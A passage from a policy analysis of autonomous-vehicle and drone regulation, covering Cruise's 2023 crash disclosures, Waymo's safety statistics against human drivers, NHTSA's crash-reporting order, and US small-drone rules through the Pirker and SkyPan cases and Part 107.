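The next day, engineers and safety staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify grounding it, given the cars' overall safety record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". The event was rare, as Cruise's cars had previously driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian. But the same fault could make a car drag another person, and a long record without such an accident is no evidence that a car will behave well when one happens.

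### What Cruise knew and what it told officials

Unlike Uber, which seldom looked at its recordings, Cruise quickly found out what had gone wrong. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer posted to a 77-person internal channel that the car had driven on after the collision. He confirmed to a colleague that he believed the woman had been underneath. More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. meeting where staff discussed it. The car's full 45-second video had been available since 2:14 a.m., but nobody at Cruise received an alert until 6:28.

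Cruise therefore had the facts before it briefed any official. The table shows what it then conveyed about the dragging.

| When | Audience | What Cruise conveyed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October, morning | San Francisco mayor's office | Played the full video over a poor connection, without mentioning the dragging |
| 3 October, 10:30 a.m. | NHTSA | Did not mention it; the video froze, and officials did not see all of it |
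| 3 October, 11:30 a.m. | California DMV and Highway Patrol | Did not mention it; the two sides disagree about which video Cruise played |
| 3 October, about 12:30 p.m. | California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services | Did not mention it; a Cruise employee says he offered the video, and the official denies it |
| 3 October, 1:40 p.m. | NHTSA | Sent the full video, at NHTSA's request |
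| 3 October, 2:37 p.m. | NHTSA | Left the dragging out of the one-day report |
| 3 October, 3:30 p.m. | City transport agency, police and fire department | Played the full video clearly and confirmed the movement when officials asked |
| 10 October | NHTSA | Left it out of the ten-day report, which gave "no updates" |
| 13 October | California DMV | Uploaded the full video after the DMV asked for it |
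| 19 October | Public Utilities Commission | Sent the full video, with a written answer that mentioned pulling over but not the dragging |
| 3 November | NHTSA | Disclosed it in the 30-day report |

Cruise's staff had planned to let the video "speak for itself" and then answer questions, but officials who could not see the car's movement did not know to ask about it. Notes from the staff's preparation for the NHTSA meeting record the deputy general counsel's view that this movement was the "Biggest issue candidly". Several people at the meeting remembered a remark that the last thing anyone would want was to move with a pedestrian underneath, but nobody from Cruise said that the car had done so.

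Cruise had assigned the written reports to a paralegal, who said he did not know about the dragging. For the ten-day report, he asked colleagues whether there was any news of the incident or of the woman's condition. One replied "Unfortunately no", meaning there was no news of her condition, but the paralegal took this as an answer to both questions. He filed the old narrative again, which left out the dragging, apparently without any lawyer reviewing it.

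The California DMV received only an insurance form, with no description of the crash. Cruise was running the car on a deployment permit, so the crash fell into the reporting gap that California closed in 2026. The DMV first learned of the dragging from another government agency.

Reporters got the least accurate account. Cruise told them that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting the woman. Senior leaders learned the truth on the morning of 3 October but decided not to correct the company's statement, and staff kept repeating it well into the afternoon. Staff also showed journalists a video that left out the dragging. The head of communications wrote that Cruise had "no obligation to share anything with the press". *Forbes* first reported the dragging publicly on 6 October, and its source was a city politician.

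### The penalties and the end of the business

On 16 October NHTSA opened an investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians. The agency listed two incidents that Cruise had reported and two that had appeared only on social media.

The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It cited the car's behaviour and Cruise's failure to disclose the dragging at the meeting on 3 October. Cruise then stopped driverless operations everywhere and recalled the software in 950 vehicles. By the end of the year Vogt had left and the company had cut 24 percent of its staff.

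In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million federal penalty for incomplete crash reports. NHTSA said it had discovered the omission by watching video it had requested from Cruise. In November Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Both sums are small compared with the current maximum civil penalty, which NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) gives as about $139 million for a related series of violations.

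Losing its California permits hurt Cruise far more, because it stopped the company's driverless service in its home city and wrecked its plans to expand there. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing the time and money needed to expand and growing competition, so the crash was probably not the only cause.

### Poor judgment or an intent to mislead

In January 2024 Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but concluded that the evidence so far did not establish that anyone at Cruise had intended to mislead regulators. Ten months later, however, the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that Cruise had accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct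 or influence its investigation. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors can still pursue the charge if Cruise breaks the terms within three years.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Quinn Emanuel concentrated on the meetings and the criminal charge concerned the written record. An innocent explanation of the NHTSA meeting is fairly plausible. Cruise sent the agency the full video about an hour before it filed the one-day report, which would be odd if it wanted to hide what the video showed.

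The report itself is harder to excuse. The order required "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". The paralegal had sent the draft to two lawyers who had attended the NHTSA meeting. One was the deputy general counsel, whose approval Cruise's policy required. The other had told a colleague that the video had cut out before the car moved again, and that he expected questions about it. The paralegal's ignorance does not explain why neither lawyer had him add a sentence about this movement. Some employees told Quinn Emanuel that they thought the report needed to cover only the collision, but the law firm found this reading inconsistent with the order.

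Both accounts have weaknesses as evidence. Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and GM, interviewed no regulators, and could not speak to some employees who had lost their jobs. Smith noted in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the firm's report quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of GM's, although Cruise had disclosed the dragging in its 30-day report only after GM urged it to. Cruise's admission is also imperfect evidence, because a company may admit to a charge partly to avoid a trial. But the admission deserves more weight on the question of Cruise's written report, because it went against Cruise's interests and Quinn Emanuel had described its own findings as provisional.

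Smith considered Cruise's treatment of the public the worst part of the affair, and argued that it had become intentional at some point. The internal messages about the press are better evidence for this than for a plan to deceive NHTSA.

### Whether the duty made Cruise more open

On the morning of 3 October, Cruise knowingly left reporters, to whom it owed no disclosure, with a false account. It planned to show regulators the whole video, and staff preparing for the NHTSA meeting did not want to "be accused of hiding the ball". This suggests that regulators' legal power made the company more open. The difference cannot be attributed to the reporting order alone, because California's agencies could also take away Cruise's permits.

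The order did less to improve the written account. NHTSA received two reports on time, but both omitted the fact that mattered most for safety, which the agency found in the raw video. NHTSA would have known about the crash without the order, because Cruise had contacted the agency before filing a report and the crash was already in the news. In this case, the order mainly made the omission punishable. Cruise's statement to reporters was at least as misleading, but it broke no crash-reporting rule.

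The punishment then made Cruise somewhat more open. The company added detail to four other crash reports, which suggests that its reporting had been thin before October 2023 too. It also had to give NHTSA its mileage, the number of cars in use, summaries of software changes and records of traffic violations. NHTSA obtained these details only after it caught Cruise leaving out information.

The reporting duties look like a modest burden, though supporters of the experience hypothesis might object that they take effort away from testing. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) estimates 19,208 hours of work a year for about 110 companies, an average of 175 hours each, or roughly a month's work for one person. Some commenters disputed NHTSA's estimates, but even three times as much work would be a small burden for a company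 running a fleet of cars.

### What other companies could learn

Rivals could learn one technical lesson from the public recall notice. It described a car that might pull over after hitting a person who was low on the ground, and any developer could test its own software for the same fault. Cruise also published a technical analysis by the consulting firm Exponent, but blacked out so much that readers could not even learn how many cameras the car had. Smith granted that competitors would probably be interested in the missing details, but thought Cruise should have released them anyway. The NTSB's account of the Uber crash had shown rivals far more clearly how Uber's software failed.

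The Cruise case offers much more on how to deal with regulators. A human driver had caused the original collision, and Cruise could have explained the dragging aloud on the first morning. Its silence gave the DMV a second reason to suspend it and gave prosecutors a case. A sensible rival would learn to disclose bad news early, but a more cynical one might tell its staff to write less down, because much of the evidence against Cruise came from its internal messages. There is little public evidence of which lesson companies took.

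Cruise's experience is also a warning that companies may not follow their voluntary safety documents. Cruise had a written playbook for serious incidents, which would have looked reassuring in a self-assessment, but at least one employee told Quinn Emanuel that staff abandoned it after the crash because it was "too manually intensive".

### The order since 2025

NHTSA kept the reporting order in 2025 but relaxed its requirements, according to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. Early that year, some people had expected the new administration to repeal the order. Since 16 June 2025, companies have had five days to report the most serious crashes, and they must report lesser crashes of automated driving systems monthly. They need to send updates only when they have new information, and usually only one company has to report each crash. They can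 also leave out many minor collisions in which another vehicle hit the automated car and the damage was no more than $1,000.

A longer deadline may lead to fuller first reports. But the old schedule gave Cruise two set occasions to correct its account, and it did so on the second. Companies should still correct errors they discover, but they no longer have a fixed date to check for them. Although NHTSA argues that reports of minor bumps seldom help its investigations, the damage threshold makes patterns among small collisions harder to see. It took many California crash reports to show how often other drivers rear-ended automated cars.

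In May 2026 NHTSA turned down requests to add mileage, near misses and independent checks to its crash reporting rules. It argued that these would burden companies or slow the reports down, and that it could ask for more during an investigation. The Cruise case partly supports this last point, since a request for video exposed the omission. But the case also shows the limits of waiting for crash reports, because NHTSA had learned of two of the four pedestrian incidents that worried it through social media. Requiring video with every report of an injured pedestrian would take less work than independent verification, and it would have caught Cruise's omission.

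The duty to report crashes still lacks a permanent basis. NHTSA had announced that it would propose a regulation to make the order permanent, according to Mondaq, but in May 2026 it was still only planning one. The present order lasts three years from April 2025. NHTSA also needs clearance from the White House budget office to collect the reports, and under federal law nobody has to answer an agency's request for information that lacks a valid clearance. The last clearance dated from March 2023 and ran for three years, and in May 2026 the agency was asking the office to reinstate it.

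## Waymo: how much driving it takes to know whether a car is safe

Before its crash in October 2023, Cruise had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian. Whether that was a good record depends on how often human drivers would have injured one over the same distance. Waymo, the Alphabet company that grew out of Google's self-driving car project, has since driven far enough to compare its own cars with human drivers much more reliably.

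### Miles without a death

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far automated cars must drive without a fatal crash before that record is good evidence of safety. Suppose a car has a probability r of a fatal crash in any one mile. The chance that it drives n miles without one is (1 − r)^n, which is almost exactly e^(−rn) when r is very small. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below r, an observer needs this chance to be 5 percent or less, so that a car with a rate of r or worse would achieve such a record at most one time in twenty. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 gives rn = ln 20, which is about 3, so n is about 3/r.

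The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph, would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

The figure of 275 million miles is a minimum because it assumes that nobody dies. A single death raises it to about 435 million. Even 275 million miles without a death would show only that the cars are no worse than average human drivers, and showing that they cause half as many deaths would take twice that distance. Kalra and Paddock found that cars about as safe as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles before their death rate could be estimated to within 20 percent.

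Less serious events give an answer much sooner because they are more common.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Event-free miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |

Crashes that set off an airbag are also common enough to be useful for judging safety. Waymo puts the rate for human drivers in its cities at 1.61 per million miles, so self-driving cars would have to drive 1.9 million miles without one to show that their rate is lower.

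Waymo estimates that an average human driver in its cities is in a crash that injures a pedestrian about once every 2.9 million miles. At that rate, average drivers would have about an 18 percent chance of covering five million miles without such a crash. Cruise's five-million-mile record was encouraging, but too short to show that its cars were safer around pedestrians than human drivers are.

### Waymo's comparisons with human drivers

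Waymo's service grew from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. Its cars had driven 127 million miles with no human driver by September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). By June 2026, the total had reached 271.3 million.

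The second total is close to RAND's 275 million miles, but it doesn't show how Waymo's cars compare with human drivers on deaths. RAND's figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths and uses a national average that includes freeways. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes. It publishes no separate comparison for them and instead groups deaths with serious injuries.

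Waymo compares the crashes it has to report to NHTSA under the Standing General Order, regardless of who was at fault, with an estimate of how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The estimate is based on police records from the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, to avoid the mismatch of road types that made Tesla's statistics look better.

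| Crashes to June 2026 | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (95 percent range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% (94–98%) |
| Injury, front of one vehicle hitting rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% (36–58%) |
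| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% (85–97%) |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% (74–94%) |

The counts in the first three rows follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The ranges come from a standard calculation for rare events that treats the human figures as exact, so they leave out any error in the benchmark. Chance alone could not plausibly produce only three serious crashes if the expected number were anywhere near 58.

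The improvement is smallest for front-to-rear collisions, which make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. Rear-end collisions also dominated California's earlier crash reports. Waymo's figures do not separate crashes in which its car hit the vehicle ahead from those in which another driver hit the Waymo, so they cannot show whether unexpected braking contributes.

Waymo's own researchers produced these figures. The latest peer-reviewed version, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles and found 85 percent fewer serious-injury crashes and 92 percent fewer pedestrian crashes. The reduction in injury crashes has stayed at 82 percent in later updates covering 170 million miles (Waymo), 220 million (Waymo, 2026) and 271 million.

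The reinsurer Swiss Re compared Waymo's cars with human drivers using insurance claims, which do not depend on the police recording a crash. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims. The reductions were still 86 and 90 percent when the comparison was limited to people driving cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years. Newer vehicles therefore explain little of Waymo's advantage, although they explained some of Tesla's. Swiss Re worked with Waymo on the research, so the study is not fully independent.

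### Objections to the benchmark

The most questionable adjustment is for injury crashes that human drivers don't report to the police. NHTSA estimates that these make up 32 percent of all injury crashes, and Waymo raises the human injury figure to include them. Without the adjustment, the number of injury crashes expected of human drivers falls from 1,024 to about 700, and Waymo's reduction falls from 82 percent to about 74 percent. Waymo makes no such adjustment for airbag crashes or serious injuries, where it finds reductions at least as large.

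Differences between cities are harder to interpret. Waymo's cars have 0.52 to 0.86 injury crashes per million miles, depending on the city, but the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, so Waymo's percentage reduction in each city depends heavily on the benchmark. San Francisco may be a more dangerous place to drive, or its police may record a larger share of crashes. Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may vary by location. Its smallest reduction in injury crashes, in Los Angeles, is still 65 percent.

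Waymo is right to count both cars in a two-car crash when it calculates the human crash rate, because it counts every crash that one of its own cars is in. Suppose that two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. There has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has been in a crash after 100, so the human figure to compare with Waymo's is one per 100 miles. A critic who divided crashes by total miles would make Waymo's cars look almost twice as bad as they are.

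The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo says it wants to measure its effect on traffic as it exists, which is a sensible aim for public health, but a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a sober professional driver needs a different comparison. Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars* (2024) describes a San Francisco study that compared Waymo and Cruise with human Uber drivers. Waymo's crash rate was slightly lower than Uber's and considerably lower than Cruise's, though the automated cars had driven too little for a firm result. It also cites the engineer Philip Koopman's estimate that unimpaired drivers travel perhaps 200 million miles per death. By the 3/r rule, a fleet would need to drive about 600 million miles without a death to show that it matches them.

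Another objection is that a robotaxi on its way to a customer has nobody inside to injure. Waymo convincingly replies that its airbags inflate even when the car is empty, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes. Its answer on weather and freeways is more limited, because its cars have driven little in snow and its comparison leaves out freeways.

Waymo also pools the miles from all its software versions, so years of good results could obscure the effect of a bad update for a while. At its recent pace of about 4 million miles a week, Waymo's cars have roughly three injury crashes a week. If an update doubled that rate, it might take several weeks to distinguish the increase from chance. Waymo says it evaluates each version before release, and that splitting the miles into smaller groups would weaken the statistics.

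Outsiders can check much of this work because Waymo publishes its mileage, the crashes it counted and the data behind the human benchmark. It does so by choice, and a rival with a worse record could keep its mileage private.

### Failures without a crash

Waymo's cars have repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). If a car passes a stopped bus and no child is in the way, there is no collision to report. The most serious kind of near miss can therefore happen many times without changing any number in the table above.

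A large service is good at finding failures like these. Suppose, with invented numbers, that some situation makes the software fail once every 10 million miles. A test fleet that drives one million miles has about a 10 percent chance of encountering it. Waymo's fleet would encounter it about every two and a half weeks.

One such discovery involved freeway construction zones. By June 2026, Waymo cars had several times driven past signs closing a ramp and into the zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). The incidents happened in San Francisco and Phoenix (ABC7 Los Angeles, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch*, 2026). The company recalled more than 3,800 cars (Dent, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*, 2026), its fourth recall in 28 months (WFTV, *Waymo recalls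 nearly 4,000 self-driving vehicles over a software issue*, 2026). By mid-July it had suspended freeway driving.

Its cars later returned to freeways, and in November the California DMV barred them. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* gives the DMV's reasons. Three cars had driven into restricted construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions, and another had tried to pass a highway patrol car that was slowing traffic. The DMV called the robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety".

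Days later Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where a person directs traffic. The first followed 11 entries into closed lanes and covered 4,488 cars, according to *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026), though The Machine Record mentions a report of 3,871. Waymo had no final fix for the freeway problem at the end of November, so the cars stayed off freeways.

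The two freeway recalls may involve related faults rather than the same one, but the June recall had not solved the wider problem. Waymo still responded much faster than Tesla did after the Williston crash. The second recall came about five months after the first, and Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem. The DMV could keep the cars off freeways without ending Waymo's service on city streets.

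Emergency crews waited longer for a fix. Cities noticed and reported early that driverless cars were causing problems at emergency scenes, but nobody had made the companies fix this by September 2026. In August 2023, officials in San Francisco and Los Angeles objected that the state was about to approve paid driverless service too early, partly because of problems with first responders. The California Public Utilities Commission approved it for Waymo and Cruise by three votes to one. On 8 July 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to developers about the same kind of problem, according to ASA's *NHTSA Urges Automated Driving System Developers to Improve Law Enforcement Interactions*. Morrison told Bloomberg that people arriving at an emergency are "not bringing extra people to drive the vehicle off". In September, *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities*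 (2026), from NACTO, an association of city transport officials, still listed the difficulty of moving the cars quickly from emergency scenes.

These cases only partly support the experience hypothesis. Large-scale service probably revealed which arrangements of cones, signs and flashing lights confused the software. But school buses, roadworks and police officers directing traffic are ordinary parts of driving, so a company or regulator could have listed them before the first paid ride and staged many versions of them on a closed track.

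### RAND's model of the cost of waiting

In 2017 RAND modelled the harm caused by waiting for nearly perfect self-driving cars. According to Waymo's summary, the scenarios included releasing cars that crash only slightly less often than human drivers, and waiting years for cars that crash much less often. Releasing cars earlier prevented more harm. Waymo cites this result as a reason not to wait for perfect technology.

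The simplified version below uses invented numbers to show why early release tends to win. In it, automated cars take over a fixed share of driving as soon as they are allowed, and human drivers would cause 6,000 deaths a year on that share.

| Invented scenario | Lives saved, years 1–10 | Lives saved, years 11–20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait ten years, then release cars that are 90% safer | 0 | 54,000 | 54,000 |
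| Release at 10% safer, improving steadily to 90% by year 10 | 30,000 | 54,000 | 84,000 |
| Release at 10% safer, with no improvement until they become 90% safer in year 11 | 6,000 | 54,000 | 60,000 |
| Release cars that prove 10% more dangerous, and become 90% safer in year 11 | −6,000 | 54,000 | 48,000 |
| Release at 10% safer, improving steadily, but a backlash bans the cars for years 11–16 | 30,000 | 21,600 | 51,600 |

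Early release is the better choice whenever the cars are at least slightly safer from the start and releasing them does not delay the better cars that would have come later. The speed of improvement affects only the size of the gain. Supporters of early release therefore have to defend both assumptions.

Kalra and Paddock's earlier work shows how hard it would be to verify the assumption that the cars start out safer. By their statistical test, proving that self-driving cars cause 10 percent fewer deaths than human drivers would take roughly 22 billion miles, or more than a century of driving for Waymo's fleet at 4 million miles a week. Proving a 10 percent reduction in injuries would take about 320 million miles, which is more than Waymo had driven by June 2026. A regulator who required cars to be "slightly safer than a human" before release would be approving them without knowing whether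 they met that threshold. Waymo's advantage on injuries is large enough to detect with far fewer miles, but its record isn't evidence that another company's car is safe.

Some evidence suggests a backlash. Brookings cites American Automobile Association surveys in which the share of respondents who feared self-driving cars rose from 55 to 68 percent in 2023. Vandals disabled robotaxis with traffic cones that year, and a crowd burned one in February 2024. So far, though, the heaviest legal consequences have fallen on the company that had the crash. Uber and Cruise each lost permission to drive after a crash, while Waymo kept expanding.

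### NHTSA's plan to test driving competencies

On 10 March 2026 NHTSA announced it would begin writing performance requirements for automated driving. It expects the work to lead to one or more federal standards, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). The agency plans to identify "behavioral competencies", the things a car must be able to do on the road, and a way to test each one. California had approved paid driverless service in San Francisco more than two and a half years before the announcement.

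The tests have to suit self-certification. Morrison wants a manufacturer to know with certainty whether its vehicle passes, and the law requires a standard to be objective and practicable. A test using a parked school bus with its stop arm extended could meet these conditions fairly easily. Specifying how a car should respond to a police officer's improvised hand signals is harder. Companies could also tune their software to a fixed test.

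Officials hope to finish the standards before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. In July 2026 NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data for them, according to its release *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. The consortium is due to run past the officials' target date. Advocates for Highway & Auto Safety, a campaign group, has warned that the consortium should not replace binding federal requirements, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*.

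NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025) proposed a voluntary scheme for evaluating and overseeing automated vehicles. Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026) reports that the agency has withdrawn a proposed voluntary programme of this kind, saying its newer policies served its aims better. In June 2026 the United States voted for a United Nations regulation on automated driving. The draft required companies to submit a safety case, as California now does. Brookings had suggested that NHTSA may have held back from requiring one because it was unclear how the agency and the courts would enforce the requirement.

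NHTSA defends the order of its work by saying it can enforce the law against dangerous vehicles while it writes the standards. It says that following up on crash reports between June 2025 and July 2026 contributed to seven investigations and prompted seven recalls. Supporters can add that officials writing tests in 2018 would have known much less about how these cars fail. If Waymo's estimates are right, delaying its service until 2029 would also have meant hundreds more injury crashes.

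Brookings took the opposite view in 2024. It said the "most glaring defect" in the system was that companies did not have to show that their cars were reasonably safe, so officials could act only after a car had proved dangerous. Waymo's good results do not remove this problem, since the same rules let Uber test in Arizona with one inattentive operator, and the public could not have known in advance which company would be careful.

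There was more reason to wait on some requirements than on others. Nobody could have set a sound limit on injury crashes per mile before large fleets had driven many miles. But a requirement to stop for school buses needed no such data, and NHTSA could have asked every company for its mileage from the first day of paid service.

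## American drones to 2016: free for hobbyists, barred to businesses

NHTSA could have required carmakers to report mileage but mostly chose not to. The FAA had less choice over small drones, because in 2012 Congress barred it from making rules for most hobby flights. Until 2014, the FAA treated nearly all business flights as forbidden.

Hobbyists and businesses often used the same aircraft. In 2013 a farmer could fly a four-pound model plane over a field for fun. If the farmer repeated the flight to look for diseased crops, the FAA considered it unauthorised, even though the plane was no more likely to hit anyone.

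### From voluntary guidance to a ban on business flights

In June 1981 the FAA published a short circular on model aircraft, which the NTSB's *Decisional Order* (2014) reproduces in full. The FAA asked model flyers to choose sites away from populated areas, stay below 400 feet, give way to full-sized aircraft, and notify any airport within three miles. Compliance was voluntary, and the circular did not distinguish between paid and unpaid flights.

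Some businesses relied on the same guidance. The photography company SkyPan began flying drones over building sites in 1996, according to *The SkyPan Case* (Snead, 2017), a paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

The FAA ended this arrangement in February 2007 with a policy notice, *Unmanned Aircraft Operations in the National Airspace System*. Government agencies could apply for permission to fly, and hobbyists could keep using the 1981 circular. Everyone else, including businesses, needed an airworthiness certificate. The FAA issued only experimental certificates for civil drones and had granted only five so far. It did not let the holders fly for pay.

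The agency's fear of collisions with other aircraft and injuries on the ground had some basis, as it counted about 50 organisations developing some 155 designs. It also promised to study a separate category for small, slow drones that stayed within the operator's sight, but businesses waited nine years for a rule of that kind.

### What Congress ordered in 2012

The FAA Modernization and Reform Act of 2012 required the agency to plan for civil drones and write a rule for small ones. Section 333 of the act let the government approve low-risk flights before that rule was ready.

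Section 336 protected hobbyists. It barred the FAA from making any rule about a model aircraft that met five conditions:

- The owner flew it strictly for hobby or recreation.
- The owner followed the safety guidelines of a nationwide community-based organisation and flew within its programme.
- It weighed no more than 55 pounds, unless such an organisation had certified it.
- It gave way to manned aircraft.
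- The owner gave notice before flying within five miles of an airport.

None of these conditions required a test or an accident report, though the FAA could still punish a hobbyist who endangered other aircraft. Congress relied on flying clubs to teach good habits, which suited established modellers better than people who bought a camera drone and had never heard of a club. Even DJI, a drone manufacturer, told the FAA that it was unclear which organisations qualified.

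### The Pirker case

On 17 October 2011 Raphael Pirker, a Swiss drone pilot, flew a $130 Zephyr model aircraft over the University of Virginia. A communications company was paying for pictures of the campus and medical centre. The FAA alleged that Pirker had flown through a tunnel with traffic in it, within about 100 feet of an active heliport, and straight at a person who had to dodge. In June 2013 the FAA ordered him to pay $10,000 for breaking a general rule against operating an aircraft in a "careless or reckless manner".

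Pirker asked for the case to end without a hearing on the facts. He argued that even if every allegation was true, the rule covered aircraft and the Zephyr was only a model. His lawyers at Kramer Levin later accused the FAA, in their *Respondent's Reply Brief* (2014), of improperly enforcing a non-binding policy statement.

The NTSB investigates accidents and also hears appeals against FAA penalties. One of its administrative law judges, Patrick Geraghty, ruled for Pirker in March 2014. Federal law defines an aircraft as any contrivance for flight in the air, and Geraghty pointed out that a literal reading would let the FAA prosecute someone for throwing a paper plane. The agency had never made model flyers register their aircraft or prove them airworthy. It had asked them to follow safety standards voluntarily, which would make little sense if compulsory rules already applied.

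Geraghty also found that the 2007 notice could not serve as the missing rule, because a policy statement does not bind the public. If the FAA had meant the notice as a rule, it should have proposed it first and published it at least 30 days before it took effect. The judge added that Congress would hardly have ordered a rule for small drones in 2012 if one had already existed.

The full NTSB reversed this ruling in November 2014. The NTSB's *Opinion and Order* (2014) began with the legal definition of "aircraft", which makes no exception for models or for aircraft without a pilot on board. Congress had written the 1958 definition to cover devices "now known or hereafter invented", and FAA regulations already treated kites and unmanned balloons as aircraft with their own rules. The 1981 circular showed at most that the FAA had chosen not to apply some rules to hobbyists, which did not take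 away its power to apply them.

The board had the better reading of the text, though it admitted the definition was very broad. But its decision was not enough to justify the FAA's ban. The rule against reckless flying applies to both hobbyists and businesses. Mondaq's *Administrator v. Pirker* points out that the board did not address the FAA's view that only unpaid flights could count as model aircraft. The board also left open whether the 2007 notice could bind a business.

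The FAA made a further argument in the preamble to its 2016 rule, *Operation and Certification of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems*. Federal statutes require a civil aircraft to have a registration, an airworthiness certificate and a certified pilot, so if a drone is an aircraft, a business cannot fly one without them. This is a firmer basis for the ban than a policy notice, but it applies equally to hobbyists' models, and for decades the FAA had not demanded certificates for those.

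The board sent the case back for a hearing on how dangerously Pirker had flown, but the two sides settled first. In January 2015 Pirker agreed to pay $1,100 without admitting guilt, according to Insurance Journal (2015). AUVSI's *PIRKER, FAA SETTLE RECKLESS OPERATION PROCEEDINGS FOR $1,100* (2015), from the drone industry's trade association, says the aim was to avoid the cost of litigation. The case clarified what counts as an aircraft, but no judge ever examined what had happened over the campus, so other operators learned very little from it about flying safely.

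### Exemptions, and the penalty against SkyPan

The FAA granted its first section 333 exemptions in September 2014. Applicants had to describe their planned flights and show that the flights would be safe, and they usually waited months for an answer. By June 2016 the FAA had granted thousands.

Section 333 did not relax pilot licensing, so these operators needed a licence designed for manned aircraft. The flying time required ranged from 20 hours for a sport licence to 250 for an ordinary commercial one. The FAA later conceded that much of this training was irrelevant. The training did not teach pilots how to keep a drone clear of other aircraft from the ground, or what to do when a drone stops responding to its controls.

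SkyPan applied for an exemption in December 2014 and described its earlier drone work in the application. The FAA approved it in April 2015, partly because of that history. Six months later, the agency sought $1.9 million from SkyPan for 65 flights made before the exemption, alleging 389 violations. SkyPan and the FAA settled in January 2017 for $200,000, or about $3,000 a flight, and SkyPan agreed to produce three public service announcements.

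Snead calls this a contradiction because the FAA relied on SkyPan's record to approve its flights and then described past flights as reckless. The criticism has some force, since one charge was that SkyPan had not displayed an airworthiness certificate inside the aircraft, where the only space is usually a battery compartment. The FAA also made more serious charges, including that 43 of the flights took place in the tightly controlled airspace over New York without clearance from air traffic control. SkyPan said it had never injured anyone or damaged property, but 65 flights without such harm are weak evidence about the risk of a rare collision.

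Snead also argues that SkyPan could rely on Geraghty's ruling in the Pirker case. That ruling stood for only about eight of the 33 months in question, and the FAA had appealed it.

The penalty also gave other businesses less reason to disclose past flights. SkyPan had been flying drones for 18 years when it applied, and its experience would have been useful to an agency writing a drone rule. The FAA was already investigating SkyPan by then, so the application did not cause the case. But other companies that had flown without permission could see that describing those flights would not protect them from a fine.

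### The 2016 rule

The FAA adopted Part 107, its rule for small commercial drones, in June 2016, and the rule took effect on 29 August. It let businesses fly drones weighing less than 55 pounds without applying for an exemption. The pilot had to keep the drone in sight, fly in daylight or twilight, and avoid flying over people who were not taking part. The usual height limit was 400 feet, as the FAA had recommended to hobbyists in 1981. Operators could apply for waivers from many of the limits.

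Cooley's *FAA Releases Small "Drone" Rule* (2016), a law firm's summary, observes that the rule allowed little that the exemptions had not already allowed. The rule made a larger change to who could fly. A new pilot had to be at least 16 and pass a written test and a security check, at a cost of about $150. The FAA did not require flying lessons or a flight test.

| | Hobbyist under section 336 | Business under the 2007 notice | Business under Part 107 |
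|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | None | Airworthiness certificate, which did not allow paid flights | Pilot certificate, plus air traffic control's permission in controlled airspace |
| Training or test | None required by the FAA | A manned-aircraft licence, for anyone who flew legally | Written test |
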